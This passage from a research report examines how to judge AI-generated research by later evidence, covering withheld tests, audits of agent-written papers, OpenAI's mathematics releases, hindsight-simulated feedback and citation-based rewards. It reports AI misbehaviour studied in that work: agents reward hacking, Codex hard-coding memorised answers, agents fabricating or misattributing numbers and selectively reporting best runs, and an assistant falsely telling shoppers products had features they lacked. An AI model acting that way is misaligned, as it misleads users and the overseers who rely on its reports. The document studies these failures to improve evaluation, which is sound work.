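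Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This may be the most important later test for a developer, because a model that has learned not to deceive could start deceiving again as its training continues. The study also left out failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

### Withheld tests as a substitute for time

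Other experiments help show when a withheld test can replace a long wait. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, agents improved about as much on withheld data as on the validation set that guided them, across all eight datasets. When the experimenters gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the withheld one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce each result using only the training data and a short description of the strategy. It failed to match the result at all 38 of those checkpoints and at only six of the other 64. Reproduction from a short description can therefore reveal overfitting on the same day.

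*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* shows that an agent can behave very differently under a better test. When the agents could see the whole evaluation, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse identifiers directly into its programs. These were largely memorised answers, and its error was about a tenth of Claude Code's, which memorised none. In the second study, which had a withheld test set, the memorised answers disappeared, and Codex still did better than Claude Code at the core task of identifying and separating the verses in the withheld recordings. However, the experimenters had changed four things at once, including what the failure reports revealed, so the withheld set may not fully explain the difference.

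Varying the conditions is a stricter test than withholding data from the same source. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 140 machine-learning tasks, each with at least three evaluation settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Models available in the spring of 2026 were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones that worked across settings. The breadth of the task also affects how often agents game the score. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of narrow ones.

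Testing on withheld data cannot reveal a problem that all the data share. In the Nurses' Health Study, for example, the women who took hormones probably differed in other ways from those who did not, so testing the finding on a withheld half of the participants would have reproduced the same misleading pattern.

Some research has no clear test to withhold from the agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that in such areas agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if they don't intend to sabotage the work. A benchmark score also can't reveal most faults in a full paper written by an agent, so finding them requires a separate audit.

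### An experiment that would isolate timing

All these experiments vary the test but not when the reward is settled. In both Anthropic studies the agents received their scores straight away, and the later tests had no consequences for them. The scores did not change the agents' weights either, so the results do not show the effects of training. It is also unclear whether the agents in the August study expected a further test, because Chen and colleagues write in one place that the agents' instructions never mentioned the withheld benchmark and in another that they included a note about it. An agent that expects a further test may work more carefully even if nothing depends on the result.

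The effect of delaying a reward is hard to isolate because later evidence is usually also better evidence. If agents with a delayed reward made sounder claims, the cause could be the delay or the stronger test. For example, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) found that training went better when the reward model was continually updated with real outcomes, but this changed the source of the reward, not its timing.

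A clean experiment would vary the evidence and the delay separately, with agents assigned at random to four groups.

| Evidence that determines the reward | Reward at once | Reward after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weak check only | A | B |
| Weak check and a stronger one | C | D |

Group A represents current practice, and group D resembles escrowed credit. Comparing A with C would show the effect of better evidence, while comparing A with B, and C with D, would show the effect of delay. Group C is impossible in much of science because the stronger evidence does not exist yet. But in an artificial task, experimenters can know the answer from the start and choose when to use it.

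*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it reports a bug, it must supply an example that a program can check. If it answers "correct" for a buggy function, it still earns the reward when a limited set of tests misses the bug. These tests could serve as the weak check, and the exact checker that is also available could serve as the stronger one. Experimenters can generate as many problems as they need. To make the task more like research, they could give the model a budget for running its own tests before it answers.

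The experimenters would run both checks in every group, so that each group used the same resources for checking, but use only the results assigned to that group. The delay could be a fixed number of training updates. By the time the reward arrived, the model would have changed and might no longer give the answer that had earned it. Groups B and D would reveal this real disadvantage of late rewards. Each group would also need several independent training runs, because answers from one run share a history.

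After training, every model would answer new problems, and the exact checker would judge all the claims that passed the weak check. The experimenters should report both the share of these claims that survived and the number that survived for a given amount of computing, because a model could do well on the share alone by claiming almost nothing.

If C and D performed equally well and both beat A, the benefit would come from better evidence, and developers who could get that evidence early would have no reason to wait. If D did worse than C, the delay itself would be harmful. If A matched C, the weak check would be good enough for this task. The experimenters could then remove some of the check's tests to find out when an early reward starts to favour fragile claims.

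That experiment would cover training but not finished models that respond to instructions. To test those, researchers could repeat the April study and tell some teams that their final credit would depend on the chat score alone, and others that it would also depend on new tasks. In both cases, the result would come immediately for some teams and after a delay for others. At $18,000 a run, ten runs in each of the four groups would cost about $720,000.

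## Audits and public corrections of results produced by AI

The methods that agents produced in Anthropic's experiments had scores, so they could be tested by measuring again. A complete paper or proof is harder to check, because a reader has to know whether the experiments took place, whether each number comes from the right experiment, and whether the conclusion follows. Researchers have begun to audit agent-written papers for these problems, and developers have published AI-generated results that they later had to correct.

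### Audits of agent-written papers

In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents the same fifteen open problems from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent wrote a follow-up paper to recent work on each problem, for a total of 135 papers. A language model then compared every paper with the files the agent left behind, and only the 21 papers that passed this integrity check went on to a scientific assessment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues attributed most of the 114 failures to work that the agent claimed but never did, or to numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

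An earlier benchmark, *MLR-Bench* (2025), produced a similar figure. Its developers found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. The benchmark covers 201 topics from machine-learning workshops and uses AI reviewers with fixed rubrics to score both single stages of research and complete papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026).

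Both figures may overstate how often agents invent data, because a paper can also fail an integrity check if its author copied a real number from the wrong run. To separate these faults, Alfaqeeh and colleagues split Kim and colleagues' 540 released judgements into individual criteria, then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, and the rest had no source.

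Suppose a paper reports a method's accuracy on one dataset as 91.2%, but that figure appears in the files as the result of a run on another dataset. A program that looks for the number anywhere in the files will accept the claim. In the data that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

They therefore built a stricter program. It scores how well the words around a number identify a particular result in the files, then compares that score with the scores of similar numbers used as decoys. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable. However, it certifies only about a quarter of claims, and the annotators could trace more than half of those it did not certify. A developer who withheld the reward for every uncertified number would penalize much accurate reporting.

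The 84% failure rate in *Into the Unknown* also depends on which model judges the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the papers to a model from a different company, with the same instructions and rubric. The second model ranked the agents' developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking may be more reliable than the failure rate, though 30 papers are too few to establish either.

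The original judge's records suggest careless reporting more than open cheating. Most failures were for papers that didn't match their code or numbers that had no source. The judge almost never recorded a failure for hard-coded values, external code or leaked test data. This fits the earlier prediction that agents will be indifferent to faults that don't affect their reward. But a real number from the wrong run can also make a result look better. Comparing each misattributed number with the correct one would help to distinguish carelessness from selection of flattering numbers, because careless copying should make results look worse about as often as better. The cause would still be uncertain, since neither benchmark varied how developers had rewarded the agents in training.

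### Faults that a manuscript can hide

Some errors are visible in the manuscript itself. The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean of whole numbers is possible for the sample size. If 17 people each give a whole-number rating, their mean cannot be 3.45, because a total of 58 gives 3.41 and a total of 59 gives 3.47. Another check, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the statistics printed beside them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that applied it to about 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. People wrote those papers, so agents are not unusual in reporting inconsistent numbers.

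Other faults leave no trace in a well-written paper.

| Fault | Can a reader see it in the manuscript? | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible or inconsistent numbers | Often | The manuscript |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence | Often | The manuscript and a specialist |
| Number from the wrong run | Rarely | Result files that identify each run |
| Experiment that never took place | Rarely | Code and execution logs |
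| Test data leaked into training | Rarely | Code and data |
| Best of many runs presented as typical | Only if the paper admits it | A log of every run |
| Result that fails on new data | No | A new experiment |

Selective reporting is especially hard to notice because every number in the paper can be real and correctly labelled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation excluded selection that the task did not allow.

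On the day an agent finishes, an auditor with complete logs could look for every fault in the table except the last. These audits therefore support requiring logs more strongly than delaying rewards. Outsiders often lack such logs, since most of the systems that Ding and colleagues audited had not released them.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, processors for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as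 the researchers without seeing their answer.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, then rejected them after tests on small datasets that they had hand-picked or artificially generated. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts for AI review dozens of times without ever receiving an acceptance, but added caveats to their existing findings instead of changing direction.

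After repeated rejections, the agents with weak papers could have claimed more impressive results, but they presented negative ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which agents inflate their results to satisfy a reviewer. Reward hacking is not among the five recurring failures that Kirgis and colleagues list, which include poor judgement about what is publishable and disregard for explicit instructions.

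Negative results can also be unreliable. Suppose half of the hypotheses are true, and an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a true one and a 5% chance of wrongly supporting a false one. Then 42% of its negative results are wrong. The reviewers objected that the agents presented negative results from underpowered tests like this one as substantive findings.

The sample is also very small. Besides the two main runs, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed nearly all the same failures. If agents inflated their results in half of all such projects, three independent runs would show no inflation one time in eight. Lack of effort could also explain the modest claims, since both main runs ended with hours to spare and less than half of the credit spent. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the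 question. Either could have lowered the scores, but neither can explain why the agents chose to report negative results.

The evaluation also does not contradict the high failure rate in *Into the Unknown*, because an agent can reach a cautious conclusion and still copy a number from the wrong run.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result used, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of the sign error mentioned earlier, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other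 two depended on.

OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A company spokesperson called this the normal, iterative course of research and said OpenAI would withdraw papers it could not fix. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer also consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Their count on 10 October was still three withdrawals and 14 repairs, or 2.4% of the manuscripts. But specialists could not have closely read 722 manuscripts, one of which runs to 199 pages, in four days.

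The three withdrawals came from one mistake, and other results in the release also depend on each other. One example is the manuscript on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can always determine if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other new results in the release that nobody had yet confirmed. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole proof would have an 86% chance. A scheme that took back rewards would need a rule for such cases, because taking back the full reward for every dependent manuscript would punish a single error several times.

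Published counts of how many manuscripts came with a machine-checked proof in Lean differ. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gave 162 of the 722 on 8 October, which is 22%. Two days later Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, and in November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, put it at about a third. The counts may differ partly because some were of manuscripts and others of problems, since 162 proofs on separate problems would cover 44% of the 372. The number of proofs may also have grown, as OpenAI had said that it would add more when it obtained them. By all three counts, most of the release had no Lean proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts very probably had none either, because a complete Lean proof of the main theorem would have let OpenAI repair the text and keep the result.

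Two months earlier, OpenAI had released far fewer results and checked them more thoroughly. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a Lean proof for each of its ten results, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. The October release left more of the checking to others. Leech and colleagues regard at least three of its results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so publishing early may be worthwhile despite a few errors. Still, some of the burden falls on other people. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found the write-ups hard to understand and sometimes short of citations, and in *oai-math-revised* they invited volunteers to improve them. A group of professional mathematicians complained that nobody in the field had asked for this work, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI.

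### What a machine-checked proof settles

A Lean user writes the theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof in steps basic enough for a computer to check. If every step passes, no sign error found years later can overturn the formal statement, unless the checking software itself is faulty.

A check like this can confirm a proof years after it was announced. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who announced in 2013 a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed the proof in November 2026. Translating proofs into formal language has also become much faster. In September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

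For results that agents can formalise, the first check of logical correctness can also be the last. A developer who rewarded only complete formal proofs would have no reason to hold back the part of the reward that depends on logic. Formal checking also helps to show how much ordinary mistakes matter. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Many errors in a proof evidently leave the theorem intact, so penalising every correction would be too harsh.

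The formal statement may still not have the intended meaning, because small details can change it. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks like the one in the paper can mean something else. Quanta Magazine reports that a Meta paper from May, which claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, was full of errors.

Checking a formal statement usually takes much less work than checking its proof. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper runs to 199 pages, but its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues concluded that this left little room for a misleading statement. They also wrote,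 on 10 October, that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Statements that introduce many new definitions take longer to check, because each definition could be wrong.

A reader also has to check that the formal proof is complete. As mvidmar explains in *The AI Architect*, Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and then treats that step as true. Lean warns about such gaps, so they are easy to find.

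Some mathematicians want more than formal verification. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is a reason to value explanations as well as proofs, but it doesn't make a formally verified theorem more likely to be overturned.

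### The Erdős problems and the question of novelty

A correct result can be wrongly presented as new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. Bloom used "open" to mean only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found ten existing papers that contained solutions.

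OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged the mistake, as Particle.news reported in *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. The claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself was wrong, but the mathematics in the ten papers was unaffected. Lean could not have prevented the mistake, because it does not record who proved a theorem first. Searching the literature and asking Bloom before posting would have prevented it.

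Attribution raises a separate difficulty. OpenAI named only itself as the author of the October manuscripts, which Friedman describes as highly unusual in mathematics. The company had argued in August that claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it was produced. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much credit belongs to earlier mathematicians whose ideas the model used. Incomplete citations can hide the use of those ideas even when the proof is correct and the theorem new. A scheme that rewards lasting discoveries would need someone to look for earlier work, and a later challenge to a result's originality could justify withdrawing some credit, just as an error could.

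### OpenAI's First Proof attempts

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems from specialised areas of mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI published its internal model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

OpenAI soon revised its assessment after feedback from experts, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct, but no longer believed that one it had been confident about was correct. Specialists were still examining several others. If OpenAI had been confident about the same five from the start, one of its six confident judgements failed as soon as experts read the proofs. Six judgements give only a very rough idea of the error rate, but they show that a developer's confidence on the first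 day is a poor basis for deciding a reward.

First Proof has an advantage over most announcements because outsiders chose the problems and OpenAI published an attempt at every one, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes. The exercise is less informative about what an agent can do alone, because OpenAI's researchers sometimes asked the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and they passed material between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting.

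### The A-Lab dispute

Laboratory science has nothing like Lean, so the first check can fail in ways that are harder to anticipate. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Software proposed the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. To identify each product, the system compared its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged, with the pattern expected from the target.

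Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis of the patterns unreliable. They also argued that the predictions had ignored disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal. Many of the supposedly new compounds were therefore probably known disordered materials.

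Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the A-Lab as a demonstration of automation, but a weaker defence of the claim to have found new materials, because that claim depended on identifying the products correctly.

The critics worked mainly from the team's own data and didn't wait years for new evidence. A specialist who examined the patterns before publication could have raised the same objections. As with the misattributed numbers in agent-written papers, a better first check might have revealed most of the problems found later.

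### From known failures to a failure rate

Calculating a collapse rate requires a count of all the claims, equal scrutiny of each, and a stated date for judging them. Famous cases rarely meet all three conditions, because people examine striking claims more closely and write about the ones that fail. The total is known for the October release, and its three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, more than three times the 0.12% retraction rate for papers from 2021. But OpenAI can withdraw a file from its own collection in a day, whereas a journal usually takes much longer to retract a paper that has already passed peer review, so the comparison is very weak evidence about whose claims are more reliable.

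The share of published results that are false also depends on how many attempts failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. It then published results on 372. Suppose each problem gets one attempt and the company's internal check wrongly accepts 1% of the failed ones. About 37 of the 372 results, or 10%, would then be false. If the check wrongly accepts only 0.1%, about four would be false. So even a check that rarely accepts a bad proof can let through a noticeable share of false results when most attempts fail. A sound Lean check avoids this problem because it accepts only valid proofs, however many attempts fail.

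Developers do not always disclose how many attempts they made. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Kirgis and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI-written papers, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten will get at least one accepted 89% of the time. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees and found that another committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one accepted, so a single acceptance is weak evidence about the quality of even that paper.

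These public cases are also hard to connect to training, because people at the company decide what to announce, when, and how strongly to word it. The Erdős mistake arose when OpenAI staff misdescribed what GPT-5 had found, so it is not evidence that training taught the model to make fragile claims. Publicity can also encourage corrections. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day, while the field was watching the release and leaving a known error in place would have been embarrassing.

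A random audit of the October manuscripts would give a better estimate of the error rate than a count of withdrawals. Specialists could draw 60 manuscripts at random from those without Lean proofs and examine each equally closely. If they found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such manuscripts contained a serious error that the same scrutiny would catch.

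## Training and evaluation by later consequences

Even a careful audit misses faults that appear only when somebody tries to replicate a claim, build on it or use it. Long-horizon evaluation means judging a result by this later evidence. A developer can wait for the outcome, simulate it, or use past cases whose outcomes are already known.

Waiting gives the most trustworthy evidence but makes training very slow. In the experiment described at the start, Qwen3-30B trained for 40 rounds. If each round had to wait two years, roughly the median time to retraction, the run would take 80 years. A developer could instead submit new claims continuously and reward old ones as outcomes arrived, but each reward would be for the work of a model the developer had probably replaced. Waiting is more practical for evaluation, since a developer can record a model's forecasts today and score them in five years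 without delaying other work.

### Simulated consequences for shoppers

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI systems that give advice. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who judges a reply right after the conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out. The benefit they expect is called the foresight value. It depends on their beliefs, which the model has just influenced, so the model can get a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic.

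The hindsight value replaces the person's beliefs with a separate model of the world. Both values are averages of the same utility U over possible states of the world s:

foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the world model.

If the world model's input excludes the conversation, the assistant cannot improve its score by misleading the user about the world. This holds even when the world model makes mistakes, because those mistakes do not depend on what the assistant told the user.

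Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) applies the idea in four steps. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A language model, acting as the world model, simulates the result. After seeing the conversation and the simulated result, an evaluator chooses the better of two interactions. These choices provide the training signal for the assistant.

In the main task, a simulated shopper chose between three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see every feature, but the shopper had to ask. Llama-3.1-70B acted as both evaluator and world model. Liang and colleagues measured the shopper's true utility as follows:

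- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

A shopper who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,000 therefore has a utility of 0.67. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

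| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable. In one example, the assistant told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did. After hindsight training, it correctly said that none did. Hindsight training improved average utility by a large amount, but the result, +0.18, is only modestly better than buying nothing.

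Liang and colleagues then tested a different model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding, and buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. The first ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 for the model trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. The second ratings, collected afterwards, were 2.65 for the immediate-feedback model and 3.71 for the hindsight model. True utility was −0.16 against 0.43, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% against 23%. An evaluator with only the first ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the models. The study covered ten shopping scenarios with pre-written replies, so it provides little evidence about longer or less predictable conversations.

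In the four-group experiment proposed earlier, this would be a comparison of group A, which gets a weak check, with group C, which gets a stronger one. Neither check is delayed, so the benefit came from better evidence rather than from waiting.

Advice to shoppers is an imperfect analogue of a research claim because its outcome is easy to simulate. The world model only needs to compare a product's features with the shopper's needs, but it could simulate whether a new drug works only if it already contained the answer. The world model can also evaluate a television without using the sales pitch, whereas anyone predicting whether a paper will replicate normally has to read the paper, which the agent wrote. That prediction is again a foresight value, which the agent can influence through its wording and its choice of what to report. Some computational claims are an exception, since an evaluator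 can rerun the code on new data and ignore the agent's argument.

The time horizon is another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only N steps ahead is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference in total utility, where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If a step is a year and γ is 0.95, the limit is 74% of that difference for a five-year simulation and 7% for a 50-year one. Even a perfect five-year simulation therefore guarantees little about an idea like Copernicus's.

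### Citations as a reward

The historical record contains many real outcomes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million published up to 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, but one has far more citations. A model called Scientific Judge reads the two titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

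Training raised the accuracy of the Qwen3-30B version from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers published in 2025, after the training period, it reached 83.1%. An answer counts only if it is right with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up research. The model writes several ideas in response to a paper, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. An idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In votes by three other language models, the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas were preferred to those of its untrained version in 81.5% of cases. Training with a judge that was not trained on citations gave 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not require the citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment shows only that language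 models preferred them.

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to write reviews and rate papers from 1 to 10. It first learned from 16,861 machine-learning papers and their human reviews. It then trained on accepted papers with a reward based on later citations. For a rating r and a citation count c,

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − t| + b, where t = min(10, c/5).

The bonus b is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rated it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. A paper with 30 citations has a target rating t of 6, so a rating of 7 earns 8.2. Any paper with 50 or more citations has a target of 10.

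The main test used 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations, where 1 means an identical order. Rasool and colleagues give more prominence to a correlation of 0.776, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers. But this covers only the 1,000 papers that later had the most citations, which no editor could have selected in advance. For 218 papers first made public after June 2024, the correlation was 0.651, compared with 0.392 for human reviewers and 0.601 for the model before it trained on citations. Most of the model's advantage over the reviewers therefore came from the first stage of training, which used no citation counts.

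### Why citations are a poor measure of truth

Neither reward depends on whether a paper is correct. Under ReviewGuard's formula, giving a rating of 10 to the retracted paper mentioned earlier, which has 1,872 citations, would earn the maximum reward of 14. A sound paper with five citations would have a target rating of 1. Rasool and colleagues describe citations as a noisy measure of attention, not of rigour, and warn against using predicted citations to accept or reject papers. The replication record supports this caution, since citations do not reliably predict which findings replicate.

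The models' results suggest that they mostly learn what appeals to readers. Scientific Judge was trained only on citations, yet it predicted conference review scores with 88.5% accuracy and online attention with 86.3%, both higher than its accuracy on citations. The three tests used different pairs of papers, so some may have been easier, but the judge evidently learned something close to what reviewers reward at the first check. Removing the body of each paper changed ReviewGuard's correlation by less than 0.04, so its score hardly depends on how the experiments are described and is unlikely to reveal fabricated or mistaken experiments.

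A reward based on citations therefore comes late but provides little of the evidence that makes a late reward useful. Failed replications and reversed medical practices bear more directly on whether a claim is true, but there are far fewer of them. The SCORE programme's replication study covered 274 claims, while Scientific Judge was trained on 720,341 pairs. Retractions are more numerous, at over 62,000, but most concern misconduct, so a model trained on them might learn to recognise paper mills and still miss honest errors.

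### When the model already knows the outcome

A test on past cases fails if the model has read how they turned out. A current model asked to judge the "arsenic life" paper may reject it because its training text included the retraction, even if it could not have found the contamination problem itself. A model that remembers the outcome in 40% of cases and guesses between two answers in the rest will be right 70% of the time without any skill at judging research. Training on such cases would also reward the model for remembering outcomes.

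*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to prevent this leakage. It gives a model only evidence from before a cutoff date, without internet access, and scores its predictions against what happened afterwards. For most models the cutoff was January 2025, and Ye and colleagues collected the outcomes that November. The benchmark has more than 30,000 questions, covering citations, conference awards, researchers' changing interests and progress on benchmarks.

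For awards, the models chose among four levels, from ordinary acceptance in a secondary track to best paper. Seven of the eleven models were more accurate on papers from after the cutoff than on those from before it. GPT-5.2 rose from 3.5% to 28.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 47.2% to 29.5%, as would be expected if it remembered some of the older awards. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may differ in difficulty or composition, so the comparison can't measure how much any model remembered. The highest score on the newer papers was 33.6%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

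Agents with tools to search the stored evidence and run code were about ten percentage points more accurate on citations than models answering directly, but little better on awards. None of the four kinds of question is about whether a claim was true.

A strict cutoff also limits follow-up. The outcomes with the longest follow-up are old enough to be in the training data, while those from after the cutoff have had little time to develop. The newer papers in Ye and colleagues' study had at most ten months of follow-up, about half the median time to retraction. One solution would be to train a model only on text from before, say, 2010 and test it on outcomes from the following 15 years. Rasool and colleagues leave an experiment of this kind to future work.

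Another solution is to test agents on questions that have been answered but whose answers are unpublished. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an accidental example. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, but had not yet published the result. In 2024 he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, which ranked the team's explanation first among five within two days. Google confirmed that the agent had no access to the team's work. This is a single success that the agent's developer chose to publicise, so it does not show how often such rankings are right.

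### Predicting which claims will replicate

The Center for Open Science ran a larger test, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received claims from the social and behavioural sciences, with details such as the effect size and p-value, and their software had to give each claim a probability of replicating. The replications had already been done, but the results were unpublished and the teams could not see them.

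The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* covers all three rounds.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, highest-rated fifth | Replicated, lowest-rated fifth |
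|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the lowest-rated fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Between the first two rounds, the organisers released the first set of outcomes for training. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. This is progress, since *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier machine systems in SCORE could not distinguish replicable claims from the rest.

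The third round is harder to interpret. Its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, and only 46% replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. Teams that had learned from those rounds may have expected too many claims to replicate. The models still separated strong claims from weak ones almost as well as in round two, but were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. The round had only 41 claims, so much of the decline could be due to chance. The table uses each team's best set of predictions, so the results look slightly better than a user could expect.

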